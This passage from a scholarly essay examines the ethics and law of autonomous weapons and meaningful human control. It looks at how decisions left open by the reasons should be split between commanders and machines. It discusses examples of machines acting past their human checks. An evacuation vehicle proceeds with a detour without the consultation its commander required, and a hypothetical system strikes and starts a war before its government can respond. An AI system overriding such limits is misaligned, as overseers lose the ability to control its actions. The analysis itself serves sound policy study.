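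The third premise is also empirical, and whether it holds depends on the machine. It could be true of a system that intercepts rockets but false of one that advises on mutinies. The premise also does not distinguish a lottery from software that ranks options by weights. Replacing a colonel's unexplained preferences with a coin toss would remove a source of favouritism, whereas ranking software would substitute another person's unexplained preferences and apply them in every town. The argument therefore supports a fair lottery better than it supports the software that armies are more likely to buy. Kozlovski would object even to the lottery, because he requires a responsive system to decide on relevant reasons rather than by random or arbitrary processes. A designer could reply that relevant reasons had already produced the shortlist and could not narrow it further.

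The fourth premise is moral, so no experiment could establish it. Someone could accept that commanders usually invent their reasons and still want a commander to choose, perhaps because a person can answer for the choice, or because an officer with discretion has a duty to exercise it.

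## The case for keeping open choices in human hands

The claim that an officer with discretion has a duty to exercise it comes from administrative law, which governs how public officials use their powers. *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) extends this duty to war and concludes that autonomous weapons are unlawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti were dissatisfied with a debate between people who judged the weapons by their results and people who held that machines should not kill even if the results were good. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to United Nations weapons experts, Lieblich (2016) argued that the first group can always imagine better technology. The talk also argued that the second group has to prefer more deaths to fewer merely because a machine is involved, and that it appeals to justice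 and due process without explaining why either applies in war.

### War as an exercise of executive power

Lieblich concedes that due process once had no place in war. The Lieber Code, which governed United States armies in the field from 1863, treated citizens of a hostile country as enemies and expected them to suffer the hardships of war. Most wars today set a state against an armed group, often in a territory whose own government cannot protect its civilians. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2014) made an earlier version of the argument in *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, where they expected armies to use autonomous weapons almost entirely in such places. There, the attacking state has power over individuals much as a government has power over the people it rules. Lieblich concludes that it owes them some of what a government owes, including having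 an official consider their case.

He finds support in existing law. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "constant care" in military operations, which he reads as a duty to exercise discretion throughout the fighting. Human rights law forbids the arbitrary taking of life, and he considers any use of force without proper discretion inherently arbitrary. He also cites a 1995 European directive that gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and he doubts that states may subject foreigners to what they restrict at home. This last comparison is loose, because states at war also bomb foreign towns in ways they would never accept at home, whether a person or a machine decides.

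The duty requires an authority to consider each decision in light of the purpose of its power and the interests of the people affected. It also forbids the authority to "fetter" its discretion by settling in advance how it will decide. Lieblich calls such discretion "bound". An official who may grant exemptions but decides to refuse every request unread has bound her discretion, even if she would have refused most of them anyway.

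A program can restrict discretion less visibly, because its output still varies with the circumstances. Suppose an army sets the weight of speed at 0.6 and lets software choose between the two plans for taking a town. Plan A wins by 6.4 to 6.2. If scouts then report more civilians along A's route and its safety score falls from 4 to 3, its total drops to 6.0 and the software switches to plan B. But the software responds only to facts that its scores cover, so if the town council offers to negotiate and the program has no entry for offers, the offer does not affect the choice. The program also cannot reassess whether 0.6 is the right weight for this town. Whoever wrote it fixed both the weight and the kinds of facts that count before the army arrived.

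Lieblich gives two reasons against binding discretion in advance. First, it fails to respect the individual, because a weapon merely factors that person into a fixed process. Second, it leads to worse decisions. The world is too complex for anyone to foresee every situation, so officials who never adjust will decide badly in the long run, even if a rigid rule sometimes turns out well.

The argument about quality has less force in an under-determined decision, since none of the remaining options is a mistake, but someone still has to notice when new facts rule one out. The argument from respect applies fully, because the people in the path of plan A may want someone to have considered them even if plan A is acceptable. A commander who studied the town, found the plans equally defensible and drew lots would arguably have considered them, unlike one who told the software to apply 0.6 at every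 town. Lieblich's duty therefore counts more strongly against ranking software than against a lottery held after deliberation.

### Programmers, deploying commanders and landmines

According to Lieblich, the duty continues "up to the last moment before pulling the trigger." A fully autonomous weapon would have to perform the duty itself at that moment, and he thinks it can't because it lacks metacognition, roughly the ability to think about one's own thinking. His objection wouldn't apply to a machine that had this ability.

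Some defenders of the weapons reply that the programmers have already exercised discretion. Lieblich answers that this only restates the problem, since the programmers did so in advance. Others say that the commander who deploys the weapon exercises discretion. Lieblich replies that if she can't predict what the weapon will do, she has not exercised discretion over it, and if she can predict it exactly, the weapon is too simple to meet the law's complex standards. If she can adjust it until the last minute, it may not be autonomous. Programming the weapon to freeze in complex situations would not help either, because recognizing that a situation is complex also takes discretion.

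The dilemma is weakest in simple settings. A commander could predict what a weapon will do if it attacks only warships in an empty stretch of sea, and a simple weapon might comply with the law there. Lieblich doubts that such settings are common in modern war. He also argues that attackers may owe some discretion even to enemy soldiers. If soldiers are legitimate targets because they are presumed to be threatening, and not simply because of their status, an attacker has to judge whether a particular soldier has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. He admits that the law has traditionally treated their status as enough to make them targets.

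Lieblich distinguishes autonomous weapons from bullets and artillery shells, which also act after the last human decision. He argues that circumstances rarely change in the short time before a bullet or shell lands, whereas an autonomous weapon may operate for long periods. Landmines also stay active for long periods, which he considers a reason to object to them. He adds that commanders know a mine is dumb and restrict its use accordingly, while they may treat a sophisticated weapon's apparent discretion as a substitute for their own.

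His talk assumes weapons that run on pre-programmed algorithms. A system that learns from data has no single line of code that sets how much speed matters, but if training ends before deployment, its tendencies are still settled before it reaches the town. A system that can take in the council's offer and reconsider the trade-off is a harder case. It might satisfy the argument about quality but not the argument from respect, if respect requires consideration by a person.

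### Orders that spare soldiers the decision

In *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, a reply in the *Cornell Law Review*, Or Bassok (2020) argues that Lieblich and Benvenisti misunderstand what an order is. He relies on Joseph Raz, who described orders as exclusionary reasons, meaning reasons not to act on certain other reasons. If a private is ordered to hold a bridge but thinks a hill is a better position, the order is a reason not to act on that opinion, rather than one more consideration to weigh against it. For Bassok, the whole point of an order is to relieve the soldier of the discretion that Lieblich and Benvenisti demand.

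Bassok finds confirmation in criminal law. A soldier who commits a crime while obeying an order may have a defence even if the order would not have survived review by an administrative court. The soldier loses that defence only if the order was manifestly unlawful, and Bassok argues that recognizing such an order does not require the tests of administrative law. If military lawyers cleared every order, discretion would no longer distinguish soldiers from machines. Bassok thinks emotion still would, because a soldier may recoil from an order that the lawyers have approved.

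The reply is persuasive about the private at the bridge, but it mostly doesn't apply to the officer who gave the order. An order can relieve a soldier of weighing the reasons because someone with authority has weighed them, or at least had the job of doing so. The officer facing the mutiny has no order telling him whether to pardon or to prosecute. If he had one, his decision would not be under-determined, and the same question would arise about the superior who issued it.

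Most commanders both receive and give orders. A colonel may be ordered to take a town by Friday, which excludes reasons for waiting until Sunday but leaves him to choose between plans A and B. Bassok's argument covers the date, and Lieblich's duty covers the choice of plan. The same is true of a sergeant whose orders leave him some latitude, and Lieblich includes subordinates in the duty.

Bassok's reply therefore helps the case for machines that carry out a commander's specific decision, but not for machines that make the decision for him. A soldier can also report that the situation has changed and ask for new orders, so even an obedient soldier need not leave the original decision as fixed as a program would.

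Writing about Israel in Just Security, Bassok argues that legal clearance moves the decision whether to refuse an order from combatants to lawyers, and replaces a judgment based partly on gut feeling with one based only on legal reasoning. Lawyers can thus narrow human discretion without any machine. If soldiers stop thinking about an order once a lawyer has approved it, keeping them in the process preserves less human judgment than opponents of autonomous weapons hope.

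Engineers could in principle build machines that refuse orders. University of Southern Denmark's *Autonomous refusal in lethal weapons* notes that chatbots already decline some requests, such as those for instructions on making mustard gas, and that a weapon might decline to destroy a target with many civilians nearby. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* doubts that armies would accept this, because they want machines that carry out their will without resisting it. A programmed refusal also applies a limit someone has set, whereas Bassok has in mind the soldier who recoils from an order that passed every test.

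### The last moment and the freedom not to shoot

O'Connell and Asaro want a person to decide close to the moment of killing, while MacIntosh answers that it matters whether the right thing happens, not who decides. Asaro argues that nobody can delegate justice to an automated process, because justice depends on human judgment. He describes due process as a right to appeal to human understanding when questioning the rules and whether they fit the case.

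Asaro's argument fits a courtroom better than a battlefield. The target of an air strike usually has no chance to question anything, whether a pilot or a program selects him. It is also unclear how much the last human decision adds when it follows from earlier ones. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, give the example of a soldier who fires at coordinates sent by a remote command centre, which may itself use software. If the attack is lawful, it isn't obvious how the soldier's decision differs morally from that of the people who programmed and deployed a weapon.

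Their own answer starts from the law of war, which permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. In their version for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, they warn that a weapon programmed to attack every lawful target it finds would turn this permission into a "non-discretionary directive." They assume for the sake of argument that such weapons obey the law at least as well as people do, so their objection would still apply even if the technology improved a great deal.

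The main illustration comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, as discussed by the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot at him but did not, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature and not a "Fascist." Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, described cases like this as "lawful, but it's awful." Alex Leveringhaus similarly says that killer robots lack the ability not to shoot.

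On this view, open choices are far more common in war than the mutiny suggests. A soldier may face one every time he sees an enemy, if he has good military reasons to shoot and good humane reasons not to, and the law and his orders allow both. The two options are also unequal, because nobody can undo a killing, while a commander can often correct a decision to wait.

Compassion is only part of the argument. Soldiers also act from anger and cruelty, and Heller (2023), in an article on how critics of autonomous weapons picture "the human", argues that anyone who counts the soldiers who show mercy must also count those who deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that the loss of choice is itself the harm. As long as a person controls the weapon, the outcome remains open, and the target can hope to be spared because of a moment of pity "or even due to sheer whim."

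Shany and Shereshevsky's reference to whim creates a problem for their argument. Suppose a designer programs a weapon to spare one lawful target in ten at random. Each target can hope to be spared, and his fate is not fixed in advance. If openness were what mattered, this weapon would provide it, yet few people who admire Orwell's restraint would think the weapon preserved that restraint. Shany and Shereshevsky anticipate weapons that imitate human restraint and admit that these would weaken their argument from the law's permissive structure. They are less sure how such weapons would affect their argument about agency, since the imitated restraint would also be scripted, but it is harder to call a random device scripted. Their better argument is that a soldier who holds his fire could have fired and saw a reason not to.

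Shany and Shereshevsky also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh the value of choice. Suppose human crews kill 100 civilians in a campaign and spare 20 enemy soldiers whom they could lawfully have shot, while machines would kill 40 civilians and spare none of the soldiers. Using machines would mean 60 fewer civilian deaths but 20 more deaths among the soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky do not say how to weigh one against the other, only that their argument sets a higher threshold for relying on results.

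### Taking a stand for other people

Chang's idea that people can create a reason by committing to one of two options on a par suggests another argument for keeping a person in charge. On this view, an officer who pardons the mutineers can also commit himself to reconciliation, which gives him a reason to restore the men to duty and see that the army pays them on time. Software that returns the word "pardon" makes no such commitment, so the choice remains as arbitrary as before.

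Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, gives some support to the claim about machines. He distinguishes acting autonomously from having autonomy. An autonomous weapon acts without supervision but within the rules its makers gave it, so it remains "an object of its operator's will", however complicated its calculations. Machine learning makes its behaviour harder to predict without making it a full moral agent. A machine with autonomy could reflect on its instructions and disagree with them. It might be able to take a stand, but Bellaby thinks it would be too unreliable to use as a weapon. An army that wants dependable machines therefore has a reason not to build ones that could take a stand.

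Chang's examples, however, are mostly of people choosing for themselves. Someone who commits to philosophy lives with that choice himself, but when the officer commits to deterrence, a ringleader goes to prison. The ringleader may fairly ask why an act of the officer's will should count as a reason to imprison him when a pardon was equally open. Saying that deterrence expresses the kind of officer he wants to be would be a poor answer. He would do better to cite the authority the army gave him to settle such cases, but then that authority justifies the choice and his commitment adds little. Personal commitments can even be a fault in someone who holds office, since they are hard to tell apart from favouritism and ambition.

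A defender of the argument might say that the institution commits through the officer. Governments do seem able to commit in this way, since a cabinet may declare that its army will protect civilians even if it advances more slowly, and voters can later hold the cabinet to this. But a cabinet can make that commitment once, by setting the weight of speed at 0.45, and leave software to apply it at every town. Plan B then scores higher each time, by 6.65 to 5.8. This version of the argument requires people to choose the weight but not to choose between the plans.

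The defender could argue for a human choice at every town by returning to the rule against fettering discretion, or by claiming that nobody fully commits to a value until they have faced the drawbacks of acting on it in a particular case. A minister who approves of deterrence in general may find that he can't support it when he reads the ringleader's file. This seems true of some people, but it is a stronger reason for a human decision in a case as grave and unusual as the mutiny than in the hundredth choice of route.

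Chang accepts drifting, which also limits the argument. An officer who pardons the mutineers because it involves less paperwork has drifted rather than committed, so no commitment would have been lost if a machine had decided instead. The argument supports giving people the opportunity to commit, and its strength depends on how often commanders use that opportunity.

It also complicates the search for post-hoc justifications, because a commitment creates its reason at the moment of choice and no earlier document will mention that reason. An officer who says at the inquiry, "I decided to stand for reconciliation," may be sincere even though the radio log doesn't mention reconciliation. His later conduct is better evidence. If he pardoned the ringleaders and then harassed them for a year, he probably did not commit to reconciliation.

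### Who goes to war when a machine decides

Deciding to go to war raises a question about authority that choosing between two routes into a town does not. Just war theory, which concerns when war is morally permissible, requires a just cause and a legitimate authority to begin the war, among other conditions. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, asks whether an autonomous system could meet the authority requirement.

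Phillips does not accept every objection to the machines. Heather Roff argues that even a defensive war becomes disproportionate if a state plans to fight it with autonomous weapons, because they would make peace harder to reach and set off an arms race. Phillips replies that any imbalance of power causes resentment, and that states must try peaceful means first anyway. He then imagines a case as favourable to the machines as possible. A state at peace has a system that watches for threats from armed groups abroad. The system combines intelligence that no human could have sifted, correctly detects an imminent attack and determines that diplomacy cannot stop it. It strikes, distinguishing civilians from fighters and capturing people where it can. It may notify the government, but too late for anyone to respond.

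Phillips then asks who went to war. On the usual interpretation, only a legitimate authority, normally a state that represents its citizens, may start a war. Here the government did not know the war was beginning, so it is hard to say that the state decided on it. One reply is that the state authorized the system in advance, as it authorizes other bodies whose acts count as its own. Phillips thinks defenders such as MacIntosh can't easily use this reply, because they picture machines that enforce the law impartially and do not express a nation's political will. But a government that does not share that picture could use the reply, for example if it had instructed the system to defend the country under stated conditions.

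Phillips also considers dropping the requirement. If a war is just in every other respect, perhaps it doesn't matter who begins it, and he finds it hard to imagine a competent machine starting the Iraq War. He counters this with Yitzhak Benbaji's view that both the people in whose name a state fights and the people it claims to benefit should be able to veto the war. For example, Americans could object to a war fought in their name, and Kuwaitis to one fought for their liberation. Their objections are evidence that the war is unjust. A system that strikes before anyone can respond removes both vetoes.

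Human governments often leave little room for a veto too, especially when they plan an attack in secret. Citizens might also approve the system before the state switches it on, but they would be approving a general policy, not a war against particular people for a particular reason. Phillips does not call for a ban. He concludes that such weapons conflict with the present requirement of authority, and leaves open whether the conflict is a reason to revise the requirement.

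His scenario is not an under-determined decision, because he stipulates that the threat is real and diplomacy cannot remove it. The argument about authority is stronger without that stipulation. Suppose a government could acceptably answer an attack with sanctions or a limited strike, and the reasons don't rank one above the other. A better calculation can't produce a ranking, so it matters more who has the right to choose. People who would have preferred sanctions can accept that their elected government chose the strike. They have less reason to accept that choice from a system whose designers happened to give deterrence a slightly higher weight. MacIntosh's shrapnel example is different because the people in that room never gave anyone authority to choose among them.

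Researchers have only recently begun to study this part of military AI in detail. A project led by Toni Erskine, a political scientist at the Australian National University, brings together scholars from Australia, the United States, Britain and Japan, with funding from the Australian Department of Defence. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) makes recommendations to policymakers, and the project also submitted its recommendations to the UN Secretary-General. *Computer Says, "War"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), published in January, introduces a special issue with 13 other articles on the decision to go to war. It concentrates on existing technologies and distinguishes automated self-defence from systems that inform human deliberation.

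Phillips's objection applies directly only to automated self-defence. When software advises a president, she still makes an executive decision, and citizens can hold her to it. The danger is that the advice changes what she deliberates about. In the same special issue, Renic's *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026) examines the just-war principle that a war must have a reasonable prospect of success. Someone has to decide what counts as success and whether a computer's estimate of 70 per cent is enough, even though the estimate may seem to settle the question. Reasonable governments differ on both matters.

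International lawyers have been less willing to exclude machines altogether. *Autonomous weapons and the right to self-defence* finds no legal ground for ruling out autonomous weapons in self-defence in advance, and judges their use by the ordinary requirements of necessity and proportionality. Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that a state using AI or autonomy in resort-to-force systems must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. A state could meet that standard by testing its system carefully and limiting what the system may do. But when sanctions and a strike are both reasonable, the standard permits either and does not determine whether the government or the machine should choose.

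## Proposals to divide the decision between people and machines

Several proposals would let a commander give part of a decision to a machine and keep the rest, most of them under the name of meaningful human control. The phrase came from a campaign for limits on autonomous weapons, and for years it had no precise meaning. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition in 2018. Kozlovski explains that they started from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if she could recognize and respond to the reasons for and against it, and if the process that produced it was her own. Someone acting under drugs or brainwashing may not meet the second condition.

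Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for machines. Tracking requires a system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances." The system has to identify those reasons, weigh them and act on the balance. "Reasons" here also covers goals, plans, norms and values. Tracing requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. Naming a duty officer on a form isn't enough to meet this condition, because the officer also needs the training and practical means to act on that responsibility.

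They use "system" to mean more than the machine. With software that ranks plans for taking a town, the system would also include the rules of engagement, the staff who score the plans and the colonel who reads the ranking. People can therefore do part of the tracking. For example, the colonel can respond to an offer of talks that the program has no entry for, if the news arrives in time.

### Which reasons a machine should follow

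The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count and how much. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) pointed out that the condition could refer to the reasons that motivate people or to normative reasons, which actually support an action. Other writers had assumed something close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues for normative reasons and considers a design that follows the wrong kind morally problematic. If a colonel prefers the fast plan because he wants a promotion, planning software built on Veluwenkamp's view would give the promotion no weight.

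Kozlovski doubts that machines should always ignore bad motives. A self-driving car should presumably refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge, but it is less clear that it should refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino with his child's college fund. His more basic objection is that normative reasons themselves often leave a choice open. Even after the software has discarded the colonel's ambition, speed still favours plan A and the safety of civilians favours plan B.

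Siebert and colleagues proposed in 2022 to set an explicit boundary, called a moral operational design domain. Engineers already specify the conditions in which a self-driving car may operate. A moral domain adds ethical limits, such as a ban on crossing lawns except in an emergency, and can list matters the car must not interfere with, such as the passenger's choice of destination. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to weapons. The naval anti-missile system Goalkeeper fires autonomously only in open waters and against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. For some machines the domain may be empty, which amounts to a ban.

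A boundary of this kind would rule out shooting all the mutineers but allow both the pardon and the court martial. A staff can also tighten the boundary until only one option is left. Suppose it allows only plans that score at least 5 for the safety of civilians. Plan A scores 4, so only plan B is left, and nobody has to weigh one against the other. But whoever set the minimum at 5 has then made the choice between the two plans, which a minimum of 4 would have left open.

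Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale comes closest to an answer. It orders reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. A driver's wish to take the wheel is a proximal reason, while her interest in arriving safely is a more distal one. Under the simplest rule they suggest, the system responds to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy takes manual control of her car, then fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car takes back control because safety is the more distal reason.

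Kozlovski objects that if the scale gives each reason a number for how much it matters, it needs a common unit, which may not exist. This objection applies only if the scale measures amounts. A bare order needs no unit, just as a spectator can say who finished first without a stopwatch. But a bare order can select the worse plan. Suppose the colonel's wish to take the town quickly is the proximal reason and the government's policy of protecting civilians is the distal one. Taken literally, the rule selects plan B, and it would do so even over a plan that scored 10 for speed and 7.9 for safety, although that plan is far better at every reasonable weight. The colonel could reply that an early end to the war is also a distal reason, and then the rule can't select a plan until someone decides which reason is more distal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves accept that reasonable people may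 disagree about which reasons a system should follow.

Kozlovski concludes that none of these approaches deals adequately with cases where the reasons leave a choice open. He suggests some remedies, such as having the system flag these cases for a person, but leaves their development to future research.

### Four rules for an open choice

A designer who accepts the objection has at least four rules to choose from. Kozlovski discusses two, personal commitment and fixing the weights, and attributes a third to Goodman (2021), that a system should make no recommendation when the reasons run out. A fourth is a lottery, although Kozlovski mentions random selection only for options that are equally good. In the two-plan example, any weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.7 is reasonable, and plan A wins when the weight is above 4/7.

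| Rule | Result for plans A and B | Time | Consistency | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the weight in advance | B at 0.55, A at 0.60 | Slow to agree on, immediate in use | The same scores always give the same plan | Whoever set the weight can explain the trade-off, but not why 0.55 was better than 0.60 |
| Let a person commit | Depends on the commander | Someone has to study the plans each time | Commanders may differ | A named person stands behind the choice |
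| Withhold a recommendation | Both plans, unranked | As long as a person takes to decide | Depends on how that person decides | Falls on whoever then chooses |
| Draw lots | A or B, with equal chances | Immediate | Similar towns get different plans, but neither plan is favoured | An officer can defend the shortlist and the draw, but not A over B |

Small changes in the scores can undo the consistency that a fixed weight provides. At a weight of 0.55, plan B leads by only 0.15, and a staff officer who raised plan A's speed score from 8 to 8.3 would reverse the ranking. Nobody can predict the speed of an attack that precisely. The same weight may therefore lead to different plans for two towns that hardly differ.

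Withholding looks modest, but Kozlovski warns that it could make a system much less useful if open choices are common. The two plans give a rough idea of the cost. Leave plan B and A's speed score as they are, and let *s* be A's score for the safety of civilians. The plans tie when

8*w* + *s*(1 − *w*) = 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*), that is, when *s* = 8 − 3*w*/(1 − *w*).

This gives *s* = 6 at a weight of 0.4 and *s* = 1 at a weight of 0.7. The software can recommend A only if A's safety score is above 6, and B only if that score is below 1. For every score in between, half of the ten-point scale, it returns both plans. If the staff accepted only weights from 0.5 to 0.6, the software would return both plans only for scores between 3.5 and 5.

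Withholding an answer therefore also depends on a debatable number, because somebody has to decide where the reasonable range ends. An impatient army could narrow the range until the software nearly always gave an answer. The same range determines which plans can enter a lottery.

Commitment takes the most time and makes the commander most answerable. If a colonel orders plan B because he has committed to sparing civilians, his superiors can hold him to that at the next town. But two colonels in neighbouring towns may commit to opposite values, and the people in one town would face greater danger because of who was in command. A lottery would give both towns the same chance of the safer plan.

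The best rule depends on the task. A machine that must act within seconds can use a fixed weight or a lottery. When a staff has a night to plan, the software can withhold its recommendation and let the commander decide. An army whose government has publicly committed to a balance has a reason to fix the weight.

### Directives written before the mission

van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise while it is happening. Prior control allows more deliberation but with less knowledge of the circumstances. They recommend making moral decisions in advance as far as possible and using real-time control for last-minute adjustments. In their view, people must make every decision that affects human values, though a machine may carry out a decision that a person made earlier.

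One of their examples is a surveillance drone. Flying low allows a thorough inspection, while flying higher protects the privacy of people below. An operator can choose between these values when the drone comes across civilians, or can decide before takeoff to forbid low flight over them. The ban saves the operator from having to choose during the flight, but it also applies when the civilians are standing beside a truck the operator would have wanted to inspect.

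They also had eight soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual rescue mission with unarmed robots. Some of the soldiers said that control mattered but should not mean approving many of a robot's activities, and the researchers suggested more control in advance as one way to avoid so many approvals. A design exercise with eight soldiers is weak evidence of what soldiers in general would want, or of what they would want with armed machines.

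*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes developing prior control into a document called an advance control directive. The directive is meant for machines that people cannot usefully supervise while the machines are acting. Some, such as defences against cyber attack, are too fast, and others, such as vessels on long voyages, are so slow that a watcher's attention fails. Swarms contain too many machines for anyone to follow each one. Devitt bases the idea on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

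To prepare a directive, a commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They run the machine through simulated missions, slowing down fast ones and speeding up slow ones so that people can follow each decision. The commander then decides what the machine may do and under which conditions. The directive records the authorized missions, the legal obligations, the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. In the field, the machine compares its situation with the scenarios in the directive, acts accordingly and keeps a record for later review.

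A directive can improve on a single fixed weight because it can contain conditions. A commander could set the weight of speed at 0.45 in general but at 0.65 if an enemy reserve is within a day's march, so that the machine selects plan B unless the reserve is close. The commander has time to think about the trade-off, and the date on the directive shows that the reason was written down before the attack. However, the directive depends on the commander's attitude to risk, so two commanders could send out identical machines that behave differently.

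The main weakness is that planners may not foresee every situation. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens if doing so might reveal the vessel's position. A directive that covers stranded boats settles the question. Without one, the vessel may sail on even though nobody has weighed the passengers against the mission. Devitt holds that commanders must take responsibility for inaction as well as action, which is a demanding standard when nobody imagined the situation.

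Devitt reports extensive evidence that medical advance care directives fail to affect important outcomes. Conditions near the end of life change quickly and are very hard to discuss beforehand in enough depth. She replies that designers can restrict what a machine does, and that a machine will keep to the agreement. Restricting the machine does help, because fewer functions mean fewer situations to foresee. Keeping to the agreement helps less, because if the situation differs from the one the planners imagined, a machine that never departs from its instructions will make the mistake worse. Lieblich raises a similar objection to binding discretion in advance.

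### Stating an intent and leaving the rest

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, adopt Devitt's phrase but base it on mission command, a practice going back to the Prussian army in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. They would give machines a commander's intent, which states an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. They think control is the wrong model for autonomous machines in war because it relies on communications that an enemy can disrupt and sacrifices the speed that armies want the machines for.

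A fictional evacuation illustrates the idea. A wounded soldier needs surgery, and aircraft cannot safely come forward. An uncrewed vehicle's software offers the commander a fast route over open ground, a partly covered track, and a slow but well-hidden path. The commander chooses the partly covered track because it helps protect the rest of the unit and should still get the soldier to surgery in time. The vehicle's orders are to put concealment before speed and to report back if its exposure to detection rises above the normal limits. It must also notify the commander, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time.

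The vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message has not got through, and starts the detour at once. The commander receives the notification partway through the detour and approves.

The commander settled the most serious trade-off by giving up the open route, the quickest way to surgery, to protect the others. The commander also set the limit on delay. Other choices passed to the vehicle or its designers without anyone remarking on them.

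The commander compared three routes, but the software had produced them and estimated their time and risk, and the commander could not consider a route it had left out. The software also had to decide how much speed to give up for concealment, because putting concealment first does not settle whether a slightly smaller dust cloud is worth making a wounded man's journey another 3 per cent longer. The order applied the 5 per cent limit to departures from the route, but the vehicle also applied it to slow driving along the route. If the 7 per cent was in addition to the earlier delay, the whole journey took 9 or 10 per cent longer.

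The failed message was harder to resolve, because the order did not say what to do if a report could not get through. The vehicle could have waited, driven back into radio range or gone on. Hepworth and colleagues say the intent was clear: save the life, maintain cover and avoid delay. Going on may well have been the best way to serve that intent, and if so, the intent settled the choice. But the commander had set the limit in order to be consulted, and had not said whether the vehicle could override it. A commander who knew of other soldiers hiding near the detour might have wanted the vehicle to wait.

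Hepworth and colleagues treat the commander's later approval as confirming the machine's competence. The approval shows that the commander found the detour acceptable, but the commander might have approved of waiting too. It therefore can't show that the commander's intent had called for the detour rather than waiting.

Human subordinates also fill gaps in their orders, and mission command relies on this. A sergeant fills them using training and experience that the commander largely shares, and the commander can ask the sergeant about them. For machines, Hepworth and colleagues propose that designers and military users work together to build in constraints and preferences like those that guide a commander. Choices that people made long before the mission would then fill much of what the commander's intent leaves out, and accidents could fill some of it. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply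 vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function gives too much weight to familiar data. Soldiers might mistake this for affection. They also expect machines to split a mission into parts and delegate these to other machines, which creates more gaps to fill.

The wording of an intent affects how much it leaves open. "Take the town quickly and spare its people" does not settle the choice between plans A and B, but "Take the town by Friday, with the plan that is safest for civilians" does, as long as plan B can be finished by then. In the evacuation story, the vehicle repeats the route and the main constraints back to the commander before it leaves. It could also report which trade-offs its software will make and what it will do if the radio fails, so that the commander could correct these before it departs.

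### Control without tracking

One criticism of meaningful human control in 2026, made by Hepworth and colleagues, is that the concept assumes a micro-managed machine with little autonomy. This is a fair criticism of versions that require an operator to watch and intervene, but neither tracking nor tracing requires continuous supervision. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has meanwhile adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control."

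Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, criticizes the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had concluded that autonomous weapons would fail it, partly because the weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. Wood replies that the law does not require a weapon to follow reasons. He gives the example of a thermostat whose owner may have a moral reason to keep an office warm, because a visiting colleague could fall ill in the cold. The thermostat can't respond to that reason, but its owner still controls it and is at fault if he forgets to adjust it. Wood also argues that some versions of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise." Requiring people to control every individual attack directly, for example, would force armies to give up anti-missile systems they already use.

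In Wood's view, people control an autonomous weapon by setting limits before they launch it. If an anti-tank weapon cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, a commander can keep it away from building sites, or use it at night when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machines. Wood assumes that whoever sets the limits acts in good faith and understands the weapon.

If Wood is right, Kozlovski's objection still applies to the people who set the weapon's limits but no longer to the weapon itself, since a machine that need not follow reasons need not be able to handle cases that reasons don't settle. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems to which users offload it. A weapon sent to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square extends the will of a commander who wants exactly that. Decision-support software, by contrast, often leads people to defer to its recommendations,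 though he grants that design and training make a difference.

Someone facing an open choice may not yet have a preference. If a colonel cannot decide between plans A and B, asks the software which is better and accepts its answer, the weighting in the program determines the choice. If he first decides to put civilians ahead of speed and then has the software work out the details of plan B, the software applies a preference he already has. The same problem can arise with a weapon or vehicle when its orders don't cover a situation. In the fallen tree example, the commander wanted the soldier alive, the unit hidden and the delay short, but had no preference about what the vehicle should do if the radio failed.

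## How governments justify autonomous weapons

Official American policy has long resembled Wood's view that people control a weapon by setting its limits before launch. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a working paper for the United Nations talks on conventional weapons in Geneva, argues that the law of war binds people and has never required a weapon to make legal judgments. A commander must judge whether an attack would be proportionate, whatever the weapon does after launch. The paper also observes that autonomous weapons seem unique in how far they let designers consider targeting questions during development. An engineer who programs a weapon's response to a situation may need to think about the law in advance, and chooses among the responses where the law permits several.

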